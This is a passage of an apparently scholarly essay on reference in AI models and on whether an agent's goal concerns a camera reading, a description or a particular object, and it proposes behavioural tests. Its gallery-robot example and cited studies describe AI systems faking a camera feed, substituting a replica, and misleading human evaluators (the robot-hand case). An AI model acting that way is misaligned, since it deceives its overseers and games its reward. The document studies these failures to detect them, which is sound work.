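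Rhee thinks these debates rely too much on the picture of a word hooked to an object. A chain of uses doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas in a given sentence. To explain this, Rhee proposes a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections that a model stores across its weights and activations. The profile is useful for explaining how a model uses a name, but it would be risky to use it to explain what the name refers to, because a profile can be as wrong as Luke's belief about Peano. Rhee avoids this problem by treating a model's reference as derived from human practice.

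Some critics reject the externalist starting point. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, for example, Baggio and Murphy answer Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position.

### What a camera adds

A model with a camera receives light from the mug in front of it, so it doesn't have to rely on what people have written about that mug. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) argue in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* that, in people, object files provide the first link between thought and the world. Vision can open a file on an object before identifying it, so a person can use the word "that" to refer to the object without describing it.

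A tracker's record of a mug more plausibly refers to that mug than a label on a single frame does, because the tracker adds later information about the same mug to the record.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images to a language model is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model trained to match pictures to captions may never have needed to track one particular mug. Video input also may not show real objects. The cups in VET-Bench are computer-generated, so a model that follows one has a record of a shape in a video, not a cup. Echeverri accepts shapes on a screen as objects that a file can refer to, but a test of whether a model's records refer to real cups has to use real cups.

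A record still refers to its original object after a brief mix-up. Goodman and Gray, in *Mental Filing, Continued…*, describe someone who follows one bird in a flock, glances at another by mistake and comes to believe that the first bird has a red tail. The belief is false, but it is about the first bird, even though the information came from the second. A single wrong sighting in a robot's record is the same kind of error. The record comes to be about something else only after many such errors, as in the Turnip case.

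### Whether the link has content of its own

Pylyshyn thought that an index can't be wrong about its object, because it doesn't represent the object *as* anything. In the thought "that is blue", only the "is blue" part can be wrong. Echeverri disagrees. Someone who sees half of one lemon placed against half of another may see a single lemon. They have made a mistake before attributing any property to it, since there is no single object there to have the property.

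Echeverri argues instead that an object file is more like a picture than a word. Parts of a picture of a dog depict parts of the dog, but no part of the word "dog" does. A file refers successfully if its elements match elements in the world that belong to one object, and if those elements in the world cause the file's elements in the right way. This account also answers the regress argument. Echeverri accepts that vision needs direct causal links, but says the links are to edges and patches of colour, which vision then combines to represent the object.

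Pylyshyn and Echeverri disagree about how to explain tracking errors. People do worse when there are more non-targets, which Pylyshyn attributed to mistaking one object for another. Echeverri replies that a purely causal index can't make that mistake, because if it moves to a new object, it is now connected to that object. A defender of Pylyshyn could say that the person has failed the task without any record being wrong, but would then need a separate explanation of why exchanges happen when objects come close together. Echeverri's explanation is that the two paths briefly look like one continuous path.

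Engineers have built both kinds of record. The identifier in a robot's object pool is a number with no parts, like Pylyshyn's index. A mask in SAM 2 has parts that correspond to parts of the mug, and it can be wrong in the way Echeverri describes if it covers half of one mug and half of another. On both views, a record can still be about your mug even if its colour entry is wrong.

### Whether there has to be a file

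Someone who believes that George Eliot was an author and that George Eliot came from Nuneaton can conclude that some author came from Nuneaton. They couldn't conclude this if they knew the second fact only about "Mary Ann Evans" and didn't realize she was George Eliot. The usual explanation is that the person who can combine the two facts has them in one mental file. Goodman and Gray think the file is unnecessary, and call their alternative "mental filing without mental files". They think it is enough that the person is disposed to combine the facts and that a source of information, such as sight or testimony, supports that disposition.

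One of their reasons is that it's unclear where a file system would keep "Ann loves Pete". It could be in Ann's file, Pete's or both. If it were in both, damaging one copy should leave the other intact, but philosophers who believe in files haven't looked for such effects. Researchers could look for them in a language model by erasing the fact where the model stores information about Ann and then asking, "Who loves Pete?"

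Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, replies that something must cause a person to combine the facts, and that whatever does so deserves to be called a file, even if it isn't a single container. By that standard, the matching tags on "Ann" and "pie" could count as a file, although the facts stay on separate words. A tester who finds no single vector holding everything about Ann can't conclude from that alone that the model has no record of her.

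Clarke also separates a file's structure from the question of which object it concerns. The structure ensures that several facts apply to the same thing. To find out which thing, one has to look at how the person or system tracks it, usually in more than one way. In an example Clarke takes from Ruth Millikan, you follow Kate at a party by her face, then by her voice from the next room, and later through what friends tell you. Similarly, a household robot might see your mug on Monday and hear from you on Tuesday that it is at the office.

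### The false-description test

Most of the time, your mug both fits its record and supplies its information, so the accounts agree. A tester can pull them apart with two mugs:

1. Let the robot open a record of your mug, which is white, chipped and beside the kettle. Another mug, green and smooth, is in the sink.
2. Freeze the stored description, but leave the tracker running.
3. In full view of the camera, paint your mug green, smooth out the chip and put it in the sink. Paint the other mug white, chip it and put it beside the kettle.
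4. Tell the robot to fetch the object that the record is about.
5. Unfreeze the description and see what the robot changes.

| Account | What the record is about after step 3 |
|---|---|
| Description | The other mug |
| Causal link | Your mug |
| Training history with a causal link | Your mug, if training rewarded staying with one object |
| Inheritance of a name | Your mug if someone had named it; otherwise the account doesn't apply |

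If the robot goes to the sink, it is using the link. If it goes to the kettle, it is using the description. Step 5 reveals more about how the robot uses the record's entries. If it corrects them to "green, smooth, in the sink", it is using them as information about your mug that can be wrong. If it attaches the record to the mug beside the kettle, it is using them to determine which mug the record refers to.

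The robot with the object pool has passed part of this test, since its records survived the recolouring of the cubes. But it matches sightings to records by kind and predicted position, so falsifying those entries while the tracker was using them would break the link between record and object. The tester should therefore falsify only the copy that the robot reads when it acts.

A defender of the description account could reply that the description "the object I have been tracking since nine o'clock" is still true. That reply is fair if the system stores something like it, and the object pool does record when the system first detected each object. The tester should then change that entry too. If the robot still goes to the sink, the defender has to appeal to a description that the robot doesn't contain.

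Behaviour alone can't distinguish between all the accounts. Two robots with the same weights would behave identically even if one got its weights from training and the other got them by chance, like Swampman, so evidence about selection has to come from training logs. For names, Lederman and Mahowald suggest using models with controlled training data, where researchers can check whether anyone had used a name for a given person before.

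A text version could read: "The guard takes the first woman through the gate for Ann, a Dutch cellist, and notes that 'Ann' has a red bag. In fact the woman is Eva, a Greek dentist. The real Ann arrives an hour later. Whose bag is red?" The guard's beliefs about who the woman is all fit Ann, but the bag is Eva's. A model that stores the bag under the name will answer "Ann". One that keeps a record of the woman at the gate should answer "Eva", and should still answer correctly when the tester changes the names and the order of arrival. That would be good evidence of a stable record, but not of reference, because Eva is invented too. To find out whether such a record is about a real woman, the tester would have to trace where the text came from.

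## Judging whether a model's goal is about a thing or about its description

A robot can have a record of your particular mug without having a goal about that mug. Suppose training rewarded the robot for ending each day with a clean white mug on the shelf. It may track your mug's exact location all over the kitchen and still leave it in the sink, because any clean white mug would satisfy the goal. What a goal is about depends on what would count as achieving it, so a tester has to look for cases in which another object, or just another camera image, would also count.

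### Three forms of goal

The owner of a small gallery points at a blue vase at nine in the morning and tells a robot to protect it until closing time. A utility function gives a number to each way the day could go, with higher numbers for better days. At least three simple ones could pass for "protect the vase":

$$U_{\text{reading}} = \mathbf{1}[\,o_T \text{ shows an intact vase}\,]$$

$$U_{\text{description}} = \mathbf{1}[\,\text{some } x \text{ fits } D \text{ at time } T\,]$$

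$$U_{\text{particular}} = \mathbf{1}[\,v \text{ is intact at time } T\,]$$

Each is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $T$ is closing time, $o_T$ is the camera image at that moment, and $D$ is the description "an intact blue vase on the shelf". $v$ is the object the owner pointed at, wherever it is now and whatever it looks like.

A vase that arrives at noon can satisfy $D$, which depends only on how things are at closing time, but it can't satisfy the last function, which requires the vase the owner pointed at that morning. Mathematically, the last function could still fairly be called a description goal, because "the object the owner pointed at" is also a description, though one that refers to an earlier event.

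Now give the robot four plans. Success is worth 100 points, and effort costs a few:

- **Guard the vase.** This costs 5 points, and the vase survives with a probability of 95%.
- **Smash it and leave the pieces.** This costs nothing.
- **Smash it and put a tough replica in its place.** This costs 4 points, and the replica survives with a probability of 99%.
- **Play old footage to the camera feed and do nothing else.** This costs 1 point. The feed is certain to show an intact vase, and the unguarded vase survives with a probability of 70%.

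| Plan | Goal about the reading | Goal about the description | Goal about this vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Smash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smash and replace | 95 | 95 | −4 |
| Fake the feed | 99 | 69 | 69 |

The robot with a goal about the reading fakes the feed, the one with a goal about the description installs the replica, and only the one with a goal about this vase guards it. If there were no replica and nobody could tamper with the feed, all three would guard the vase, so a year of good behaviour in an ordinary gallery wouldn't show which goal a robot has.

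### Goals about what the camera shows

Alex Turner's *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* (2019) explains why a goal defined over observations is hard to repair. Even a wise and careful judge who scored every image from the agent's camera couldn't tell whether a black image was good or bad, because many different situations produce one. If the reward is for blue pixels, the agent may look at blue objects, or it may show itself a solid blue image forever. Which it does depends on what the environment allows, so nobody can tell from the reward function alone what behavior it will encourage.

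Identical objects make this worse. The original vase and a perfect replica produce the same image, so no judge scoring a single image can favour the original. Turner notes that the problem disappears when the agent can observe the full state of its environment, at least in the simple settings covered by existing proofs. But that only helps here if the state records which vase is which. Scoring the whole day's video would also help, because the judge could then see the swap.

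An alternative is to score the agent's model of the world instead of its images. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent first learn a model $q$ of its environment and then compute

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and $z$ is one way the hidden parts of the world might have developed. The agent scores each possibility and weights it by how likely the history makes it.

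The history $h$ includes the agent's own actions. If a robot plays old footage into the feed, that action is in $h$, so its model no longer uses the feed as evidence about the vase. Faking the feed therefore gains the robot nothing and makes dangers harder to notice.

Hibbard analyzed an agent that scores a point when its action matches a hidden switch. The agent has to infer the switch's position from two readings, which it can override. The hidden pattern has a 1% chance of jumping at each step, so old readings go out of date, and an agent that overrides its readings ends up closer to guessing. Hibbard proved that this agent leaves its readings alone, but he offered only examples, not a general proof. He also noted that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by overriding its readings.

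### The pointers problem

Scoring the model raises the question of what its parts correspond to. The alignment researcher John Wentworth called this the pointers problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). A latent variable is something a model infers rather than observes directly. Cameras deliver coloured pixels, so even "the vase" is a latent variable. Wentworth argues that nearly everything people value is latent, and that people care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. For example, if someone you knew went missing ten years ago, you may want them to be happy even though you'll never find out whether they are.

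An AI that learns from people's judgments can easily aim at people's estimates of the things they value instead of the things themselves. In Wentworth's example, an AI asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures. People give low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, but they don't notice killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that people prefer killings to go unreported.

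A mild version of this happened in a 2017 experiment described in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). A simulated robot hand moved between the camera and an object, and human evaluators mistakenly thought it was grasping the object. One remedy would be to ask the AI what it knows about the true state of the world, but according to the paper, how to do this is an unsolved problem.

An estimate can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to think they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world determines whether they are happy. A robot guarding two vases could have the same problem if it saw one of them in a mirror and recorded the reflection as a third vase. It might spend all day guarding this third vase, which doesn't exist.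 Its calculations would work as usual, but no outcome would count as having protected that vase.

The difficulty is greater when one agent helps another. A robot that helps you will inherit your mistakes if it plans with your model of the world, but its own model may not represent the things you care about. For example, you may distinguish your grandmother's vase from its replica, while the robot's model records only how many blue vases there are.

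### Diamonds and what happens when the model changes

A well-known thought experiment in AI alignment asks for a program that makes as much diamond as possible. It seems an easy goal to define, since diamond is carbon in which each atom has bonds to four other carbon atoms. Finding what corresponds to diamond in whatever model the agent learns is called ontology identification. (An agent's ontology is the set of things its model says exist.)

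If the agent's model can be any program that predicts its camera data, it may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon in that simulation. The designers could instead require every model to consist of atoms, with carbon as type 6, and count the type-6 atoms bonded to four others, but this works only until the agent discovers that atoms have parts.

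A sensible agent would decide that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along. But an agent that can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms might explain the new data by concluding that it lives inside a giant computer, made of such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamond in the world outside that computer and might ignore the diamonds around it. Even the sensible agent has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon, because its original goal doesn't specify this.

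In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) proposed translating a goal from an old model to a new one. Let $U$ score the states of the old model, and let $\phi$ match each state of the new model to one or more states of the old. The translated goal is then $U \circ \phi$, which scores each new state using its old counterpart or counterparts. De Blanc chose $\phi$ so that each model could predict the other's behavior as well as possible.

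In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it thinks has four cells, then discovers that there are five. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the corridor in the old model to the same end in the new one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as it should.

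With the same numbers, the result is less obvious for an agent whose goal was to stand in the *third* cell. Under the translation, the new third cell scores 0.496 and the new fourth cell scores 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if its owner meant "next to the right-hand end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left", and we can't tell which from structure alone.

The translation can't pick out one of two duplicates either. De Blanc required it to depend only on how each model's states behave, not on their labels. If two identical vases play the same role in the new model, its structure doesn't determine which one is $v$. The translation needs extra information, such as each vase's past.

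*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, observes that human values concern high-level things such as tables and chairs, so they can survive a drastic change in what we believe about particles. A goal about a vase would probably survive new physics for the same reason. The survey leaves open what happens when the high-level model changes. For a household robot, an ordinary software update that replaces every object's identifier could be such a change.

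### When two models are sure to share a concept

The main later answer to the pointers problem gives a condition under which translation is certain to work. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent has latent variables that explain everything the two parts have in common. One agent can be sure that its latent variable $\Lambda$ is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, only if

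$$X_1 \text{ and } X_2 \text{ are independent given } \Lambda, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, and $\epsilon$ is small. The condition on $H$ means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas meets the conditions because you can work it out from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, one portion gives no further information about another.

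In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. Given the second batch, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about which side was more common in the first. Two observers will therefore nearly always share the concept of the coin's majority side.

If you own one of two identical vases, the fact of which one is yours can easily fail this test. Let $X_1$ be a photograph from the morning and $X_2$ one from the evening, with an even chance that the vases were swapped in between. Each photograph shows the vases' colour and kind, but neither shows whether they were swapped, so a full bit of uncertainty remains. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were instead videos of the whole day, the fact would pass the test, because each video would show any swap. On this theory, whether two agents can share the concept of one particular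 thing depends on whether both have access to its path.

Research on natural latents has mostly used examples such as gases, trees and dogs in general. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) calls for more attention to the difference between a category and an instance, and proposes a particular ball named Bluey and a particular dog named Fido as test cases. There are no results for these test cases yet.

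### De re, de dicto and de se

Philosophers have older names for the distinction between the last two utility functions. A *de re* goal is about a particular thing, and a *de dicto* goal is about whatever fits a description. Suppose a robot's goal is to obey the head of security, who is Ann. Under either reading, the robot obeys Ann while she holds the post. If she resigns, a robot with the de re goal keeps obeying her, while one with the de dicto goal obeys her successor.

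A goal about a particular thing is therefore safer in some cases but not in others. A robot should usually obey whoever fills the role of operator, but when it gives drugs it needs to track the particular patient, because a robot that gives them to whoever is in bed 4 will harm somebody when the ward moves its patients.

A goal de re can also start from a description. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find Smith in the model it has learned, perhaps using descriptions such as a name, an address and photographs. Whether its goal is de re depends on what it does later. Suppose Smith moves away and another John Smith moves into his house. An agent that used the description only to find the original Smith keeps its goal about him, while an agent that applies the description again switches to the new man. Hibbard allows the match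 to change as the agent learns, and leaves the details of matching to other research. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps searching.

A *de se* goal is about oneself, as in "keep my battery charged". No name can replace "my", because a robot that learns that Unit 12 has a low battery won't go to the charger unless it also knows that it *is* Unit 12. If an engineer copies the robot, the two copies' goals are worded the same, but each copy charges a different battery.

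This distinction matters for an AI that learns values by watching people. People mostly look after other people, so the AI could infer that they care about human beings in particular (de re), about any creature with certain traits such as intelligence (de dicto), or about their own kind (de se). All three interpretations fit much of what the AI sees, but an AI that copied the de se version would care about AIs.

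### Whether goals about real things require tracking

The tests in the earlier sections suggest an argument that some models can't have goals about real things because they don't track objects. On this argument, a goal about a real thing requires representing that thing, which requires tracking it.

The conclusion is too broad, because many goals concern kinds of things rather than particular ones. A diamond-maker doesn't need to know which diamond is which. A robot that keeps the number of dirty mugs low could look at the kitchen every minute and remember nothing from earlier looks. These goals are about real diamonds and mugs, but a system can pursue them using only labels.

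The argument is much stronger for goals about a particular person, file or vase. Suppose two vases look alike and the robot's internal state is the same whichever of them is $v$. The robot will act the same way in both cases, so if it can save only one vase, it will save $v$ half the time on average. Even if its goal is about $v$ in a philosopher's sense, the goal can't guide the robot to $v$.

That reasoning requires something to record the difference, but it doesn't have to be the neural network. A serial number under the vase would be enough. A file system keeps an identifier for each file, so a language model can protect one particular file by passing the identifier along. A model can also protect a particular object by reconstructing the object's history from its text when asked, as long as that text remains available. The network itself needs to track the object only when nothing else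 in the system does.

Losing track of an object doesn't end a goal about it either. People keep looking for a lost dog and don't accept another of the same breed as a replacement. Suppose somebody shuffles two identical vases behind a curtain in the gallery. The robot can guard one closely, giving it a 95% chance of surviving and the other a 70% chance, or split its attention, giving each a 90% chance.

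| Plan | At least one vase survives | The original survives |
|---|---|---|
| Guard one | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| Split attention | 99% | 90% |

A robot that needs only some vase or other gains almost nothing by protecting both, and would guard just one if that were slightly easier. A robot whose goal is about the original vase gains 7.5 percentage points by protecting both. Whether a robot protects both can therefore reveal that its goal is about a particular vase, even when it no longer knows which one that is.

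Tracking also isn't enough to give a system such a goal. SAM 2 follows outlined objects through a video, and it can track a falling vase without having any goal of protecting it. Even an agent that can act may track an object accurately but make little use of that information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models moving through grid worlds described in text, and found that the models often represented the state of the world and the value of actions more reliably than their behaviour reflected. Finding the vase in an agent's activations with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the agent is trying to protect it.

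### Three replies to the argument

A model can understand which object you mean without having that object's survival as its goal. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation, including causal and teleosemantic ones, and a capable model surely also understands "my grandmother's vase". That is good reason to think a model's learned concepts are enough for goals about kinds, and about individuals as well known as Paris. But a robot that gets a reward whenever you press a button marked "thanks" could understand exactly which vase you mean and still put a replica in its place that you won't notice.

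Another reply is that history determines what a goal is about, whatever the network contains. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's names can refer because of its designers' intentions. By the same reasoning, a robot built to protect this vase would have a goal about this vase. That may correctly describe the robot's purpose, but it doesn't predict its behavior.

In a 2021 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They had wanted the agent to seek the coin, but getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same rewards throughout training. Similarly, training a robot in a gallery without replicas would support all three vase goals equally.

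Current models may also have no goals at all in the sense the argument needs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes the opposite view of language agents (language models with a memory and a planning module). One such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the paper argues that its behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning that goal.

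The disagreement is partly about how much a goal requires. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on the interpretationist view, even very simple creatures can have goals. That view does not require consciousness. But the party is also a weak example, because no particular party existed when the agent started planning, and any successful party would have met its goal. The agent could have that goal without having a goal about any particular thing.

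A gallery owner needs to know whether the robot's choices depend on the image, the description or the vase. Researchers can find this out by experiment without first settling the dispute over whether the robot has goals in a richer sense.

### A test of what the goal is about

One test uses two identical vases. The owner points at vase A, labelled "7", and tells the robot to protect it. A camera always points at the first of two plinths, where A starts. When a warning sounds, the robot can put a glass cover over one object. Before each choice, the tester puts the robot closer to the other vase than to A, so a robot whose goal doesn't distinguish between the vases should cover the nearer one.

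| Change, starting afresh each time | Goal about the reading | Goal about the description | Goal about vase A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swap:** A and B change plinths in full view | Covers B, now on camera | Covers B, the nearer | Covers A |
| **Duplicate:** a third identical vase, C, appears beside the robot | Covers A, still on camera | Covers C | Covers A |
| **Rename:** the label "7" moves from A to B | Covers A, still on camera | Covers B | Covers A |
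| **Hide:** an opaque box goes over A | Removes the box or puts B on camera | Covers B | Covers the box |
| **Falsify the reading:** the robot sees someone switch the feed to old footage | Covers nothing | Covers B | Covers A |

A tester can't identify the robot's goal from a single row. After the duplication, for example, a robot with a goal about the camera image makes the same choice as one with a goal about vase A. The tester should compare the robot's choices across all five rows and repeat each row with the vases and the camera in different places. A robot choosing between two vases at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking A ten times out of ten.

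A robot might also fail because it can't follow the vases, so the tester should ask it where A is after each change. If it doesn't know, its choice reveals little about its goal, and the tester should slow the exchange down. The tester can also shuffle the vases behind a curtain and see whether the robot splits its attention between them.

In another control, the owner still points at A but says, "Keep one blue vase safe. I don't mind which." The robot should then cover the nearer vase. If it still walks to A, it has a habit of going to whatever people point at, and its earlier successes are weaker evidence of a goal about A.

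A tester can give software agents a text version of this test. Two customers have the same name and identical orders, and the agent has to keep one of the orders from being cancelled. The tester can swap the orders' positions in a list, add a third, rename the accounts, leave the order off the summary page, or make the status page show "active" after a cancellation. Order numbers would make the test too easy, so the tester should remove them, leaving the event log as the only way to tell the customers apart.

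With access to the activations, the tester can also swap the records of A and B inside the robot. A robot with a goal about A should then cover B, since it now takes B to be A. If it doesn't, the result would be hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues found that transplanting written reasoning from another decision changed an agent's actions, but their changes to its activations during reasoning had only limited control over what it did.

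### How close existing experiments come

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that applies these five changes to one agent and compares the three forms of goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no agreed way to work out what an agent's goal is. In experiments that are among the closest to such a test, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through text grids to a goal square, and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

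In one test, researchers swapped the agent's starting place with the goal square. The agent did about equally well, so it wasn't relying on the goal being in a familiar place. But each grid had only one goal square, so an agent pursuing that particular square would have behaved the same as one pursuing any goal square. The agent could also see the whole grid at every step, so it never had to keep track of anything.

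Arghal and colleagues' experiments with keys show why the test needs a control for habits. When a door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An observer who saw only those runs might conclude that the agent had a goal about the key.

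Arghal and colleagues also trained probes that could recover a map from the agent's activations, showing roughly where the agent and the goal were. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the agent had reasoned about its next move, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the move. A tester who looks for a representation of the goal's object only when the agent acts could therefore miss it.

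*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) examines the difference between a reading and the state behind it. It uses a simulated jet engine with two hidden conditions, wear and dirt. Wear builds up slowly, and dirt masks it, but the agent can clean the dirt off. Because the simulator provides the true state, researchers can use a probe to compare it with what the agent represents. This is a good setting for distinguishing a goal about healthy readings from a goal about a healthy engine, but with only one engine, it can't distinguish a goal about this particular engine from a goal about any engine that fits the description.

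The robot with the object pool comes closest to the swap test with a physical object. It picked up a cup that someone had moved while its arm was reaching. Its engineers had written the rule that ties the target to a record, so the result shows that a designer can build a goal about a particular object into a system. No one has tested whether a network can acquire such a goal through training alone. The simplest experiment would train agents to protect one of two identical objects, rewarding half of the agents only when the original survives and the other half when either object does, and then run the five changes on both groups.
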